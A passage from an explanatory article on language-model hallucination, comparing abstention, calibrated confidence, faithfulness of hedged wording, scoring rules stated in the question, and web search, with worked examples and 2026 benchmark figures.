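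For birthdays, the error-free strategy is to act as a database and answer only with dates seen in training. In the earlier example of 2,000 people with two possible dates each, a learner that reads 1,000 documents sees the birthdays of about 787 people, or 39%, and can answer for them without error. If it guessed for the other 1,213, it would be right about half the time. By not guessing, it avoids about 607 errors and gives up about the same number of correct answers.

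Noise rules out a guarantee of this kind. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) showed that, under certain conditions on the noise, a learner that may abstain can match the performance of the best rule in its class. It declines a smaller share of cases as the data grow. But even the best rule can be wrong when outcomes are random, and the method requires a computation that is generally impractical.

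### Two calibrated models

Two models can be equally accurate and equally well calibrated, yet lose very different numbers of right answers by abstaining. Suppose each answers 100 questions. Model A assigns 95% confidence to 60 of its answers and 40% to the other 40, and its accuracy in each group matches its confidence. Model B assigns 73% confidence to every answer. If neither abstains, both get 73 right, with A getting 57 from its first group and 16 from its second.

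| Penalty for an error | Threshold | Model A answers | Model A's score | Model B answers | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 73 | 100 | 73 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 60 | 54 | 100 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 60 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, model A makes 3 errors instead of 27 and gives up 16 right answers, or two for every three errors it avoids. Model B cannot separate the questions, so it can only answer all of them or none. At 0.5 it answers all of them and makes 27 errors, and at 0.75 it answers none and gives up all 73 right answers.

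Model A separates right answers from wrong ones better than model B, which does no better than chance. The AUC is 0.83 for model A and 0.5 for model B, with ties counted as half.

Real confidence scores can hide a similar mixture. Judging by the percentages, 34 of the computer-security answers that Fedorova and colleagues examined came from reasoning that had considered several plausible answers. Withholding those 34 would remove 17 of the 22 wrong answers but also 17 correct ones.

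### The cost of cutting errors to 5%

Yona and colleagues call the right answers lost through abstention a "utility tax", and they estimated its size with a simulation. They generated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, and drew a confidence score for each. Right answers tended to score higher than wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped, with an AUC of 0.71. They then calibrated the scores almost perfectly, so that any remaining loss came from how poorly the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

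In a simulation, raising the confidence threshold until wrong answers fell from 25% to 5% of all questions discarded 52% of the right answers. Out of 100 questions, the model would answer 36 correctly and 5 wrongly and abstain on 59, so about 12% of the answers it gave would still be wrong. Under the simulation's distributions, reducing that 12% to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers, because some wrong answers also have very high confidence.

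A model that better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones has to discard fewer right answers to avoid errors. Achieving the same cut in errors would mean discarding about 28% of right answers at an AUC of 0.85, and less than 5% at 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues found that published AUCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, although many of those results come from older models such as GPT-4.

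These losses depend on the assumed shape of the confidence scores as well as on the AUC. Model A has an AUC of 0.83, yet it cuts errors from 27% to 3% by giving up only 22% of its right answers, because most of its right answers fall in a group with few errors. The simulation therefore shows that calibration isn't enough, but 52% is not a general estimate of the share of right answers lost by abstaining. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole trade-off between errors and right answers, since a single AUC doesn't determine it.

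Yona and colleagues conjecture that language models may never separate truths from errors perfectly. They cite studies in which classifiers trained on a model's internal activations generalised poorly, and an experiment that trained models to confess their errors. The training worked for deliberate violations of safety rules but not for hallucinations. Other researchers think that models do represent the truth internally and that better methods could extract it. Yona and colleagues doubt that this holds for the whole range of obscure facts, but they haven't ruled it out.

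### Expressing uncertainty instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues propose that a model should use "faithful uncertainty", answering even when it is unsure, in words that match its confidence. If a model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers, it can give the user all of them, marked as uncertain. To avoid errors, it would have to withhold them all, including the 60% that are right.

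They measure a model's confidence in an answer by how rarely it contradicts that answer when asked again. If it contradicts "3 March" in four out of ten further attempts, its confidence is 0.6. They then estimate how likely a reader would think the answer is, judging only by the wording. The score for a response is

faithfulness = 1 − average gap between the wording and the confidence,

where the average covers all the claims in the response. A flat statement that readers take as certain would score 0.6 here, and "probably 3 March", if readers take it to mean 60%, would score 1. On a version of this measure that gives equal weight to each confidence level, a model whose wording has nothing to do with its confidence scores 0.5. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

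The proposal reduces confident errors without reducing the number of false answers. Model A could answer all 100 questions and mark 40 of its answers as doubtful. The user would then receive the 16 right answers among those 40, along with the 24 wrong ones. Model B could hedge every answer in the same way, but its hedges would not help the user choose which answers to check.

Faithful wording also can't correct a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and say only more knowledge will fix them. These cases still count as confident errors under the definition used here.

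Training a model to hedge is difficult because the right wording depends on the model's knowledge at the time. A fixed set of examples may teach it to express doubt about facts it would get right, or to copy hedging phrases without matching them to its confidence. Some developers may also worry that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can flag a single date or line of code without hedging everything else.

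### Stating the penalty in the question

To apply Chow's rule, a system needs the penalty for a wrong answer, but a typical test question doesn't include one. In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rules in the question. They tested these in February 2026 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

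They compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers twice, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Without stated scoring, the published scores imply these percentages, which may be off by a point because of rounding:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
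|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed about 68% of the errors of Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, but it also removed 14%, 14% and 27% of their correct answers, respectively. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, removing the same share of errors would remove about 38% of correct answers. Abstention therefore lost fewer correct answers on these questions than the simulation suggests, though the check left 9–20% of questions with wrong answers. It also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

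The researchers then added a sentence to each question stating the credit for abstaining, which was equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for an error. When the penalty was 0, they told the model to make its best guess, and the check chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. The check now improved the score of every model at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, for instance, it raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.18 to 0.30.

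With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. A model that followed Chow's rule with accurate probabilities would have an expected score of at least zero, because it would answer only when it expected to gain. The negative scores are therefore strong evidence of overconfidence.

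A smaller comparison in the same article directly measures how many correct answers a model gives up by abstaining. With no scoring stated, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly. When the researchers told it to guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly. By abstaining, the model had therefore given up 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and avoided 55.9 points of errors, or nearly ten errors avoided for each correct answer lost. The ratio is so favourable partly because the model knew few of the answers, so most of the guesses it withheld would have been wrong.

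The experiment shows that open rubrics would favour a method that reduces hallucination, but it did not test whether training on such questions makes models more reliable. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a deployed system usually has to estimate how much an error would matter.

### Error and abstention rates in 2026

Newer models know more, but they still give up some correct answers to avoid errors. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. The remaining 29.8% includes both errors and abstentions. On a 12-language test based on Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language, the model's error rate was 12.1%, the lowest of the models compared.

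In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without access to sources. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If Anthropic calculated this score as in an earlier report, by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, then wrong answers increased slightly more than right ones. The change looks more like a lower threshold for answering than a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

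Confident wording also remains a problem. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Wording that reflected the model's uncertainty could help in those cases, because the uncertainty was detectable.

Published error rates are much lower when models can search the web. OpenAI reported average hallucination rates of 0.6–5.7% with web browsing on three tests of factual writing, for five models from the GPT-5 generation and the previous one. These tests differ from SimpleQA, so the difference in error rates doesn't measure the effect of search. Developers' figures also depend on how they run the tests. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy say that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-6 Astra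 does not always properly explain its evaluations.

### Which gaps search can fill

Search can supply facts that were missing from the training data or that the model was trained on but didn't retain. It can therefore provide much of the missing knowledge behind the bound for birthdays and make up for much of the limited memory that leads to invented references. It cannot supply information that no accessible source contains.

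| What the system lacks | What search can do | What the system can do if search fails |
|---|---|---|
| A fact recorded in an accessible source | Find it | Abstain or hedge |
| A birthday that nobody has published | Nothing | Abstain |
| The result of the next coin toss | At best, find the odds | Report the odds |
| Which Georgia the user means | Nothing | Ask, or give both capitals |
| The truth behind a widely copied mistake | Help, if it finds an independent source | Say what most sources report |

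Kalai and colleagues argue in OpenAI's summary of their work that accuracy will never reach 100%, no matter how good search becomes, because some questions have no available answer. A system that searches therefore still needs to be able to abstain.

A system that can search also needs to detect when a search is needed. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and each confidently gave a different wrong answer, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Their article gives the answer as the Production Guild of Great Britain. A search might have found this, but a system that doesn't detect its own uncertainty may not run one.

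Yona and colleagues describe adding search as a shift from a storage problem to a control problem. A system with search no longer has to store every fact, but it has to determine when its stored information is enough to answer, and whether to rely on that information or on a source that contradicts it. They cite studies in which search agents searched far more often than necessary. A system that is poor at assessing what it can answer can still have a low error rate until a search fails or returns a bad source.

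If the two models with 73% accuracy could use search, Model A could answer 60 questions from memory, with 3 errors, and search for the other 40. Model B has the same confidence for every question, so it would have to search for all 100 or accept 27 errors.
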